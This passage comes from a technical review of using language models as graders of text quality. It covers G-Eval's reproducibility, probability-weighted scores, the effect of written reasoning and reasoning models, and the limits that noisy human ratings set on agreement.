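| Published version | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.433 |

Chiang and Lee call the numbers "quite different", but for tau this is true only of the preprint's fluency figure. The published fluency figure nearly matches their recalculation, so Liu and colleagues may have recalculated it themselves before publication. The figures for the other criteria differ from Chiang and Lee's by 0.006 to 0.024. These differences are too small to change the ranking of methods, but they remain unexplained.

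The released fluency prompt differed from the instructions given to the human raters. It used a scale of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5, which produces more ties, and it defined fluency quite differently, so the model and the people were judging different things. Chiang and Lee also found that the released fluency results came from a prompt without evaluation steps, while the prompts for the other three criteria included them. If the published fluency figure comes from those responses, it is not a result of the full method.

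For Topical-Chat, Chiang and Lee had to write their own prompts because Liu and colleagues had released only the SummEval ones. This matters because G-Eval's results were sensitive to small changes of setup, at least with ChatGPT. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 cut the Pearson correlation for relevance from 0.403 to 0.263. Telling the model to act as a careful human evaluator cut the one for coherence from 0.450 to 0.308. (Chiang and Lee's alternative prompts, which asked for an explanation as well as a score, were much steadier.)

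Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction. The published version has the new fluency figures and corrects the 1-to-10 scale in the preprint's diagram, but it keeps the old averages and the wrong caption on the Topical-Chat table.

### How does G-Eval do with newer models?

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, reran G-Eval on SummEval with two open-weight models, and ran UniEval on the same machine. Here are their Spearman correlations beside GPT-4's from 2023:

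| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-4 (2023) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| G-Eval, Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| G-Eval, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
| UniEval, rerun | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Gemma averages 0.56 when fluency is excluded, slightly above GPT-4's 0.55 in 2023, and 0.42 when it is included, about the same as UniEval's 0.43. Qwen did worse than Gemma on every criterion despite being more than twice the size. UniEval scored all the summaries in five minutes, while G-Eval took more than four hours with Gemma and almost 18 with Qwen.

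(Anyone consulting the paper should ignore the gaps printed in brackets beside G-Eval's results. They match the distance from UniEval's published correlations, not G-Eval's.)

Fluency is a problem for other graders too. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives ordinal alpha between SummEval's experts and two newer graders, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5. Alpha was between 0.47 and 0.65 on the other three criteria, but on fluency it was −0.38 for Gemma-3 and −0.19 for Qwen-3.5. A grader much stricter than the experts could produce a negative alpha, but strictness can't explain Spearman correlations near zero. Most of the summaries may be so fluent that there is little variation to track, though UniEval's 0.34 suggests that there is some.

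It is hard to say how much of this comes from the prompt, because researchers use SummEval's criteria in different ways. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compares how three papers had LLM graders rate fluency. One used the original definition but added irrelevant material about a speech disorder, another gave no definition, and the third made up its own. Some papers also replaced the 1-to-5 scale with 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. SummEval's human raters saw five summaries at a time, whereas LLM graders are usually given one or two.

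Newer models can also fail at the step where the software reads the score. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried G-Eval's four SummEval prompts on seven open-weight models and got Spearman correlations from −0.06 to 0.63. At the position where the software read the probabilities, the most probable token was never one of the permitted scores, so the weighted score came from whatever probability was left for the digits.

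Renormalizing hides this failure because it always produces a plausible number between 1 and 5. That number can still track human ratings fairly well, as the 0.63 shows, but it may not. Guo and colleagues recommend recording the total probability of the permitted answers and treating a total below half as a warning. It often helps to write the start of the model's reply so that a score has to come next. In their main experiment, where models forecast how many readers would answer a question correctly, this raised the median total from below half to above half for all nine models tested. Narayanan's prompt for Qwen2.5, which asked for a single digit, didn't have this problem.

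All these reruns used open-weight models, which are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results don't show how closely scores from G-Eval's prompt can now match human ratings.

### G-Eval as a baseline

Researchers still compare new graders with G-Eval, but they don't always use the full method. *MILE-RefHumEval* (2026) uses the GPT-4 version as its baseline on SummEval. The baseline prompts in *SCALES* (2026) are G-Eval's without the evaluation steps, and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) reuses the coherence prompt, also without the steps. Leaving the steps out is reasonable because they added little in 2023, but comparisons with these shortened baselines don't test new graders against the full method.

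Outside news summaries, G-Eval's correlation with human ratings depends heavily on the model. *ReFEree* (2026) treats G-Eval as the previous best method for judging whether summaries of computer code are accurate. The correlation was about 0.40 with GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.15 to 0.25 with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Giving GPT-4.1 mini related information as well as the code raised the correlation to between 0.42 and 0.46. The paper's own method, which checks a summary in finer detail, improved on G-Eval by about 15% with the same model.

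G-Eval did far worse on one task in a to-do list app. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, had people compare messages that different models had written for the app's users, and then ranked the models by each grader's scores. The Spearman correlations with the human ranking were:

| | Daily pep talks | Recommendations for organizing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval without probabilities | 0.41 | −0.55 |
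| G-Eval with probabilities | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| SLMEval | 0.48 | 0.57 |

On the recommendations, G-Eval tended to give higher scores to the models that people liked least. Most other automatic metrics did too, which suggests that people wanted something from the recommendations that these metrics don't measure. But these correlations compare rankings of whole models, so chance could explain much of the result.

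SLMEval also had an advantage because it uses a sample of human preferences to estimate how strong each model is, then multiplies the grader's scores by that estimate. On FairEval, a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers, its lead over G-Eval was smaller, with 58.8% accuracy against 45%. A GPT-4 grader that corrects for the order of the answers was more accurate than both, at 62.5%, but cost about three times as much as G-Eval.

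## Do probability weighting and written reasoning bring scores closer to people's?

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and has the grader give a score without writing an analysis first. Later experiments mostly support the averaging. The evidence on written reasoning conflicts, partly because researchers turned the graders' answers into scores in different ways.

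### Weighted score or most likely score?

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested probability weighting and written reasoning with four graders, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The graders scored answers singly, compared them in pairs and ranked longer lists. The answers came from MT-Bench, which has human votes, and from RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Some RewardBench preferences are based on correctness rather than taste, such as when one of two programs has a bug. The weighted score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. These cases share graders and answers, so they are weaker evidence than the same result from 120 separate experiments.

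The weighted score's main advantage is that it breaks ties. Suppose the most likely scores tie on 20% of pairs and order 90% of the others correctly. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy is 82%. If weighted scores order 65% of the tied pairs correctly and don't change the order of the other pairs, accuracy rises to 85%.

Tau-b would fall slightly in this example, from 0.72 to 0.70 if people tied no pairs, much as it did for G-Eval with GPT-4.

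*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that weighting can keep information that the most likely score loses. It constructs two sets of probabilities that have the same most likely score but different weighted scores. The proof does not show that the extra information matches people's judgments.

The loss is greater for yes-or-no verdicts because there are only two possible values. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" instead of the printed verdict in its main comparison. The paper tests graders on checking reasoning rather than on matching human ratings.

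### When is the most likely score the better choice?

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) state in *JudgeMoE* that if a grader's probabilities match the distribution of human ratings, the weighted score has the smallest expected squared error of any single number, while the most likely score has the best chance of being exactly right.

In the earlier G-Eval example, summary B had probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 for scores of 1 to 5, giving a weighted score of 3.38. If one person's rating followed these probabilities, predicting 3.38 would give an expected squared error of 0.72, compared with 0.86 for predicting 3. But a prediction of 3 would have a 50% chance of matching the rating exactly, while 3.38 could never match a whole-number rating. The most likely score therefore suits percentage agreement and plain kappa, while the weighted score suits most uses of correlation.

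Real graders' probabilities need not match human ratings, so *JudgeMoE* also tested both kinds of score. The graders were open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, prompted to give only a score. The texts included summaries, dialogue replies and translations. Weighted scores correlated better with human ratings in most of the usable runs. The best scale was much less predictable. Each of the five tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, came first for at least one combination of grader and dataset.

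The comparison left out runs in which a grader gave every text the same score, because the correlation is then undefined. Weighting might help a grader whose most likely score is always 3, so leaving these runs out may understate the benefit.

Chiang and Lee's temperature change provides some indirect evidence that probability weighting helps. They averaged sampled G-Eval scores from ChatGPT, and when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlation with human ratings fell on all four SummEval criteria. A lower temperature moves the average toward the most likely score. If a 3 is 1.67 times as likely as a 4 at a temperature of 1, it is about five and a half times as likely at 0.3. They also averaged 5 answers instead of 20 at the lower temperature, but they found that using more than 5 made little difference.

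### How precise are the probabilities?

A weighted score can have many decimal places without being that precise. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* shows what happened when ChatGPT rated the same research article five times. It answered 3* every time, but the probabilities changed:

| Run | Probability of 3* | Probability of 4* | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
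| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.08 |

The answer was worded identically in the last four runs, so wording can't explain the changes. In this example, a gap of less than 0.1 between two articles is too small to interpret safely.

Even so, one run with probabilities was at least as precise here as 20 runs without them. The five weighted scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the average of 20 sampled answers, each with a probability of about 0.12 of being a 4*, would have a standard error of about 0.07. Five runs on one article give only a rough idea, though.

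### Alternatives to the average

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried other ways of using score probabilities to choose between two texts. One, a risk-averse mean, lowers a text's average score if much of its probability lies well below that average. Another, the probability of superiority, is the chance that a score drawn at random for one text is higher than one drawn for the other, with a tie counting as half.

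The average score, the probability of superiority and a risk-averse mean can rank the same two texts differently. Suppose a grader gives text B a 3 with probability 1, and gives text A a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3. Text A has the higher average, 3.1, and a 0.7 probability of superiority. A risk-averse mean could still rank B higher because A has a 0.3 chance of scoring only 1. If A's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, its average would drop to 2.8, below B's, but A would still rank higher by probability of superiority, at 0.6.

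Wang, Zhang and Choi found that methods with some aversion to risk often improved accuracy. Whether risk aversion is appropriate depends on how the scores are used. An editor who wants to avoid publishing a terrible summary has reason to penalize text A, while someone who will read several drafts and keep the best does not.

The average alone also leaves out useful information. Liu, James and colleagues trained a small program to combine the scores of six graders into a prediction of human ratings, and varied what it received from each grader. These are the average Spearman correlations with human ratings over ten combinations of dataset and scale:

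| Information from each grader | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Most likely score | 0.263 |
| Weighted score | 0.310 |
| Both scores | 0.367 |
| Summary figures calculated from the probabilities | 0.378 |

Using both the weighted score and the most likely score was clearly better than using either alone. For example, a weighted score of 3.4 means something different when the most likely score is 3 than when it is 4. Adding the detailed summary figures brought a further gain small enough to be chance. These correlations are for the trained combination, so a single grader would not necessarily gain as much from weighting.

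### Three things called "chain of thought"

Papers on LLM graders use "chain of thought" for at least three kinds of text:

- G-Eval's evaluation steps, which are the same for every text;
- an analysis of the particular text, which the grader writes before its score;
- an explanation of the score, which the grader writes after it.

G-Eval has only the evaluation steps, so evidence about them says little about the value of reasoning through each text.

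### What happened when ChatGPT could explain itself?

Chiang and Lee tested all three kinds with ChatGPT, along with a prompt that simply replaced G-Eval's form with an open question: "How coherent is the summary?", followed by the scale. They averaged 20 answers for every score. Here are the global Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
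|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with evaluation steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Open question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

For coherence, the correlation with human ratings was 0.450 with G-Eval's method (top row), 0.635 when the prompt asked for an analysis, and 0.557 when it asked for an explanation after the score. The latter two prompts had no evaluation steps, and their gains were larger when compared with the score-only prompt that also had none.

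But the open question accounts for much of the improvement. ChatGPT mostly answered it with just a number, as it did with G-Eval's form, yet the correlations rose sharply on every criterion except relevance. Asking for an explanation after the score was no better than asking the open question on consistency and fluency, and seems to have helped only on coherence and relevance.

The Topical-Chat results need more caution. Chiang and Lee's table of global correlations gives 0.725 for groundedness when ChatGPT analyzed the reply first, about twice the 0.358 for a score alone. However, the four Pearson correlations in that row are identical to those in the appendix's table of input-level correlations, while every other ChatGPT row differs between the two tables. One row was probably copied into the wrong table, and 0.725 fits better among the input-level figures:

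| | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with evaluation steps | 0.445 | 0.498 | 0.579 | 0.685 |
| Score only | 0.431 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.666 |
| Open question | 0.572 | 0.523 | 0.676 | 0.747 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.610 | 0.771 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

At this level, the evaluation steps made little difference except on engagingness, where they lowered the correlation. On naturalness, the open question did as well as the analysis, and on the other three criteria it did better. Chiang and Lee advise always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyze, but on this dataset changing the question was at least as useful.

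They also noticed that writing an analysis first can make a grader follow a bad criterion more closely. When ChatGPT wrote an analysis before scoring fluency, its scores correlated much less with the human raters' scores under G-Eval's mismatched prompt than under the raters' own criterion, probably because it kept to the written definition as it reasoned.

### Why could an explanation after the score matter?

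An explanation written after the score can't influence it, but the request for one can, because it is part of the prompt. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation makes ChatGPT favor scores that are easy to explain, and that scores close to people's are easier to explain. This is possible, but the open question suggests a simpler cause. Any change to the prompt can change the probabilities of the scores, and G-Eval's "scores ONLY" form may just have been a poor prompt for ChatGPT. A prompt that asks for an explanation may also resemble texts in the training data in which a careful reviewer gives a score and then justifies it.

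A user can ask for an explanation and stop the model once it has given the score. This takes little more computation than asking for the score alone. The token probabilities also remain usable, because no single line of reasoning has influenced them.

### Reasoning first can narrow the probabilities

Wang, Zhang and Choi got less encouraging results from written reasoning. When their graders scored answers one at a time, they were more accurate without it in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning also narrowed the spread of probabilities, often leaving nearly all of the probability on one score. The weighted score was then close to a whole number and lost much of its ability to separate similar texts.

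The spread doesn't necessarily disappear, because it can move from within a single answer to between answers. For a score $s$ and a piece of reasoning $R$,

$$\text{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_R[\text{Var}(s \mid R)] + \text{Var}_R(\mathbb{E}[s \mid R])$$

The left side is the total spread of the scores a grader would give if it started over many times. The first term on the right is the average spread that remains after a given piece of reasoning, and the second is the variation from one piece of reasoning to another. Reading the probabilities after one piece of reasoning captures only the first term.

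Suppose a grader without reasoning assigns a summary a 60% probability of scoring 3 and a 40% probability of scoring 4, for a weighted score of 3.4. With reasoning, it assigns 98% to a 3 and 2% to a 4 in three runs out of five, and the reverse in the other two. A single run then gives a weighted score of 3.02 or 3.98. The average over many runs is still 3.4, but an average of 20 runs would typically be off by about 0.1.

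Wang, Zhang and Choi used one prompt that asked for a short explanation, and generated one explanation per text by always taking the most probable next token. Their result is therefore strong evidence against reading the probabilities after a single short explanation, but not against averaging them over several explanations.

Reasoning did help most of their graders rank two answers side by side. A likely reason is that the grader can then reason directly about the differences between the answers. When it scores them separately, it may find a minor fault in each and give both a 4. A narrow distribution also does less harm in a pairwise comparison, because the grader only has to choose the better answer.

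### Why do the two studies disagree?

| | Chiang and Lee | Wang, Zhang and Choi |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B |
| How they got a score after reasoning | Average of 20 answers, each with its own analysis | Probabilities after one explanation |
| Test | Correlation with human ratings of summaries and replies | Accuracy at picking the better answer |

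The two experiments probably disagree in large part because they obtained scores differently. Chiang and Lee's averages include the variation between 20 different analyses, which a single explanation misses. Without reasoning, reading the model's probabilities once provides nearly all the information that 20 sampled answers would. Chiang and Lee's experiment is the better guide for someone who can afford many reasoned answers per text, and Wang, Zhang and Choi's is better for someone who can afford only one.

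This can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also did better on SummEval when it gave its score first and then explained it, an order in which averaging 20 answers gives reasoning no special advantage. The prompts mattered too, since Chiang and Lee compared explanations with a score-only prompt that ChatGPT handled badly. ChatGPT's age is a less convincing explanation because Wang, Zhang and Choi tested small models as well as GPT-4o.

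The tasks also test different abilities. A grader can raise its correlation over all 1,600 SummEval summaries by getting better at spotting the very bad ones. Choosing between two good answers depends more on small differences, which a grader loses when it gives both the same score.

### Do models trained to reason grade better?

Those experiments used prompts to make models reason, but since late 2024 developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared several early reasoning models with similar models that did not reason. They used G-Eval's prompts for summaries and measured Kendall's tau among summaries of the same article. They also used Eval4NLP, a set of summaries whose human ratings are not online, so the models could not have seen them in training.

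Each cell gives the correlation for the reasoning model and then for its counterpart:

| | SummEval average | SummEval consistency | Eval4NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 | 0.351, 0.399 | 0.565, 0.331 | 0.583, 0.630 |
| R1 Llama 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315, 0.375 | 0.228, 0.293 | 0.556, 0.624 |
| R1 Qwen 32B, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355, 0.393 | 0.540, 0.449 | 0.564, 0.619 |
| R1 Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174, 0.228 | 0.251, 0.312 | 0.368, 0.488 |
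| o3-mini (high effort), GPT-4o mini | 0.337, 0.346 | 0.242, 0.430 | 0.644, 0.634 |

The "R1" Llama and Qwen models are smaller models trained on R1's reasoning. Every reasoning model had a lower SummEval average than its counterpart, and only o3-mini beat its counterpart on Eval4NLP, by 0.01. Ties might explain part of these gaps, since a model that comes to put nearly all its probability on one whole-number score may produce more ties.

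Larionov and colleagues present factual consistency as an exception, but reasoning helped there in only two of the five comparisons, and o3-mini did far worse than GPT-4o mini. Reasoning might be expected to help with consistency because the grader has to check each statement against the article. On coherence, o3-mini was ahead of GPT-4o mini, 0.482 to 0.321. It is also uncertain how well matched these two models are, since OpenAI had not said how they were related.

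More reasoning made almost no difference on SummEval, where o3-mini averaged 0.335 at low effort, 0.333 at medium and 0.337 at high. It did help with English-to-German translations, where o3-mini's Pearson correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.577 at high. The translation prompt asked the grader to find individual errors and rate their severity. On the same task, GPT-4o mini reached 0.410, while Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason first, reached 0.590, slightly higher than o3-mini at high effort.

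o3-mini also tended to reason longer about texts to which it gave low scores. At high effort on translations, the correlation between the length of its reasoning and its score was −0.474. Longer reasoning went with slightly smaller errors too, but that correlation was only −0.118. Larionov and colleagues take this as support for letting the model reason more. The comparison of effort settings is better evidence, because the texts are the same at each setting, and it supports them on some translations but not on summaries.

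In one example of poor reasoning, DeepSeek R1 overstated the seriousness of two minor problems in a translation. A long search for faults can make a grader stricter than people without making it better at telling good texts from bad ones.

### Newer tests favor reasoning, but measure something else

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model, which Qwen 3 models allow. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that these models graded more accurately with reasoning on. Better prompts improved their accuracy with reasoning off, but it remained lower than with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the models also kept the same verdict more often when the researchers introduced possible sources of bias, about 91% of the time compared with 85%.

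*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested graders without the explanation they wrote before a verdict. Most became less consistent with their own other verdicts. On difficult comparisons, the effect varied widely. Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

These results show that reasoning can make verdicts more consistent, which is useful but doesn't guarantee agreement with people. A grader that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and still disagree with people much of the time. The results therefore don't contradict Larionov and colleagues, who measured how well scores followed human ratings of single texts.

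All these reasoning models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Newer models might reason more usefully about quality, but the older results give no reason to assume that skill at mathematics or programming carries over to rating a summary's coherence as people would.

### Does weighting still help after long reasoning?

In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to compare two texts, allowing ties. After reasoning, a model gave nearly all the probability to one verdict, so weighting the verdicts by their probabilities added little. The researchers instead counted verdicts over repeated runs.

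A simple majority vote wastes some of that information, because it treats a 5–4 result the same as a 9–0 result. Dadkhahi and colleagues measured the size of the lead with

$$m = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{a+1}{b+1}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of votes for the two texts. For 5–4, $m$ is 0.09, and for 9–0 it is 1.15. Their method also takes account of how many votes were ties. It then uses a small set of labeled comparisons to decide how large a lead has to be before one text counts as better. Across several datasets, this gave smaller errors and higher pairwise accuracy than majority voting and other standard ways of combining answers.

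For single scores, the equivalent is to average the scores from several runs. This helps only if the reasoning leads to different scores between runs, which it hardly did for GPT-4o in the G-VEval experiments. Scoring a small sample of texts several times would show whether the scores vary enough to justify the extra computation, since the model has to reason through the text again in every run.

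## How much agreement is possible when the human raters disagree?

An expert might give the same summary a 3 one day and a 4 the next. No grader can predict this random variation from the summary, so even a perfect grader's correlation with human ratings stays below 1. A correlation of 0.6 may therefore come from a weak grader, noisy ratings, or both.

### Reliability and the ceiling

Reliability measures how consistently a group of raters scores the same texts. The usual model treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. The "true" score here is just the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. If $T$ is the variance of the true scores and $E$ is the variance of the errors, the reliability of a single rating is

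$$R_1 = \frac{T}{T+E}$$

This is also the correlation we would expect between two raters. Averaging the scores of $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{T}{T+E/k} = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

A perfect grader would give every text its true score. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows that its correlation with the average human rating would be the square root of the reliability. The errors are unrelated to the true scores, so the covariance between the true scores and the human averages is simply $T$, and

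$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{T\,(T+E/k)}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

For coherence in SummEval, Narayanan estimated a single expert's reliability at 0.559. For the average of three experts, the formula gives 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792, and the ceiling is √0.792 = 0.890. More experts of the same kind would raise it, but with diminishing returns:

| Experts averaged | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
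| 1 | 0.559 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.864 | 0.929 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.963 |

The ceiling on agreement is higher than the reliability because a second panel of people would add its own noise and a perfect grader would not. A grader can therefore follow a panel's average more closely than another person does.

Some papers use "upper bound" for a figure that is lower than this ceiling and that a grader can exceed. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 language models with human ratings from 20 datasets, and took the agreement between one rater and the combined ratings as the upper bound. On a dataset of generated recipes this bound was 0.65, and GPT-4o reached 0.78, which means it tracked the average rating better than a typical single rater did.

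### Correcting a correlation for noise

Dividing a grader's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well it would correlate with noise-free ratings. The largest grader that Narayanan tested, Qwen2.5-32B, had a correlation of 0.568 with the experts' average coherence ratings, which gives a corrected value of 0.568 / 0.890 = 0.64. By the argument in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026), a grader near the ceiling has little room to improve even if its correlation is well below 1, but Qwen2.5-32B is not near the ceiling.

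The correction assumes that raters make their errors independently, which is doubtful for SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round of rating to 0.71 in the second, when the experts could see one another's scores. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single expert, the ceiling for three experts rises from 0.82 to 0.94. Some of the gain presumably came from fixing mistakes. But if experts also deferred to their colleagues, their ratings look more reliable than they are, which makes the ceiling too high and the correction too small.

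Differences in strictness can instead make the estimate too low. Narayanan found that one expert's coherence scores correlated at 0.722 with the average of the other two, but a single-rater reliability of 0.559 implies a correlation of only about 0.63. The implied correlation is probably lower because the reliability estimate draws ratings from different experts for different summaries, which makes a constant difference in strictness look like noise. All three experts rated every summary, so a constant difference can't affect the correlation between one expert's scores and the others' average. Working back from 0.722 gives a ceiling of about 0.92.

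Raters may also disagree more about some texts than others, and some texts may have more ratings. Cumlin's version of the ceiling allows for both:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^2}{m_i}}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the average ratings of the $n$ texts, $s_i^2$ is the variance of the ratings for text $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of ratings that text has. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 texts with at least three ratings each.

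Squaring this ceiling should give the correlation between two similar panels. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that two panels had rated, so he tested this by splitting the raters of four datasets (two of speech, one of films and one of music) into halves. On three datasets, the prediction from one half was within 0.01 of the actual correlation between the halves. On the fourth, the prediction was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

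A ceiling applies only to the set of texts and the kind of correlation it was calculated for. Cumlin examined a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech:

| Recordings | Correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

The ceiling is lower for clean recordings and for those with bursts of distortion. The corrected correlations, which I calculated by dividing the first column by the second, are also lower for these recordings, so noisy ratings explain only part of the program's poor results on them.

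For the same reason, we can't compare the 0.890 ceiling for SummEval with G-Eval's 0.582 for coherence. The ceiling is for a Pearson correlation over all 1,600 summaries, while G-Eval's figure is a Spearman correlation among summaries of the same article, which differ less in quality.

### Separating clear cases from disputed ones

A single correction for the whole dataset doesn't show where a grader goes wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, grouped items by how far people had agreed about them. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The grader, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the human majority. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha for one half of the dataset:

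| Human agreement on the item | Share of items | Between people | Grader and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The grader gave a different answer on 11% of the items where all five human raters agreed. These errors are the most worrying because those items have the clearest right answers. They are not visible when all items are pooled, and the grader then seems as good as a person.

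Elangovan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated grader that assigns labels at random. If two people disagree on every yes-or-no question, their agreement is 0%, but the random grader agrees with each of them about half the time, so it looks better than a person. If the two people agree on every question, the random grader still matches only about half their answers, which is clearly worse than their 100% agreement with each other.

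However, the comparison with "between people" is less fair than it looks. On all items together, 0.70 is the agreement between two individuals, while 0.72 is the agreement between two majorities, which are less noisy. A perfect grader would therefore score well above 0.70. In the unanimous group, agreement between people is 1.00 only because the researchers chose items on which all the raters agreed. A sixth person would surely have disagreed with some of those answers. Testing whether the grader is worse than a person on the clear cases requires ratings from someone whose answers were not used to form the groups.

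The same analysis of G-Eval's original coherence scores shows how much depends on the statistic:

| Summaries | Alpha between experts | Alpha, G-Eval and experts | Spearman's *ρ*, G-Eval and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Experts unanimous (12%) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Experts most divided (21%) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

G-Eval had its highest Spearman's *ρ* but its lowest alpha on the summaries that the experts scored unanimously. It ranked these summaries fairly well but often gave them different scores from the experts'.

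An LLM grader may answer almost as consistently on items that divide human raters as on items where they agree. Over repeated runs on MNLI, the alpha between Claude's own answers was 0.97 on items where the human raters were unanimous and 0.93 on the items they disputed most. Running it more times would therefore do little to correct its mistakes or to reveal which items divide people.

### Comparing the spread of ratings

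For criteria that depend on taste, Elangovan and colleagues proposed comparing the whole spread of human ratings with the grader's, using a measure called binned Jensen-Shannon divergence. The calculation has four steps:

1. group the texts by their median human rating;
2. within each group, find what share of all the human ratings were 1, 2, 3 and so on;
3. do the same for all the grader's scores, including repeated runs;
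4. calculate the divergence between the two sets of shares, and average it over the groups, weighted by their size.

If $P$ is the human shares in a group, $Q$ is the grader's and $M$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when people and the grader have no scores in common. Suppose that for texts with a median rating of 4, people gave 20% threes, 60% fours and 20% fives, while the grader gave 60% threes and 40% fours. The divergence would be 0.19.

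This measure can reveal scoring patterns that a correlation misses. Mistral Large v2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the experts on coherence, slightly higher than G-Eval's, but it hardly ever gave a 5. The experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

The measure's weakness is that it pools all the texts in a group. If people split evenly between 3 and 4 on every text, a grader that randomly gave half the texts a 3 and the other half a 4 would get a perfect score of 0. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss large errors on single texts and recommend reporting it alongside correlations for the texts on which people agree.

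### When one person would accept several answers

The spread of ratings doesn't show whether raters hold different views or each find the question hard to settle. "Is this comment toxic?" may have no single answer if the instructions don't define "toxic" or the surrounding conversation is missing. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which one rater would consider more than one answer reasonable. Most rating tasks force that rater to pick one. Raters could instead mark every answer they would accept, and Guerdan and colleagues call these answers a response set.

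Take two comments, and suppose that raters who would accept both answers pick one at random when they have to choose:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Answer "toxic" if forced to choose | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Comment B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Forced choice gives the same result for both comments, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic has a stronger case for removing comment B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit. Adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions would be enough to recover them.

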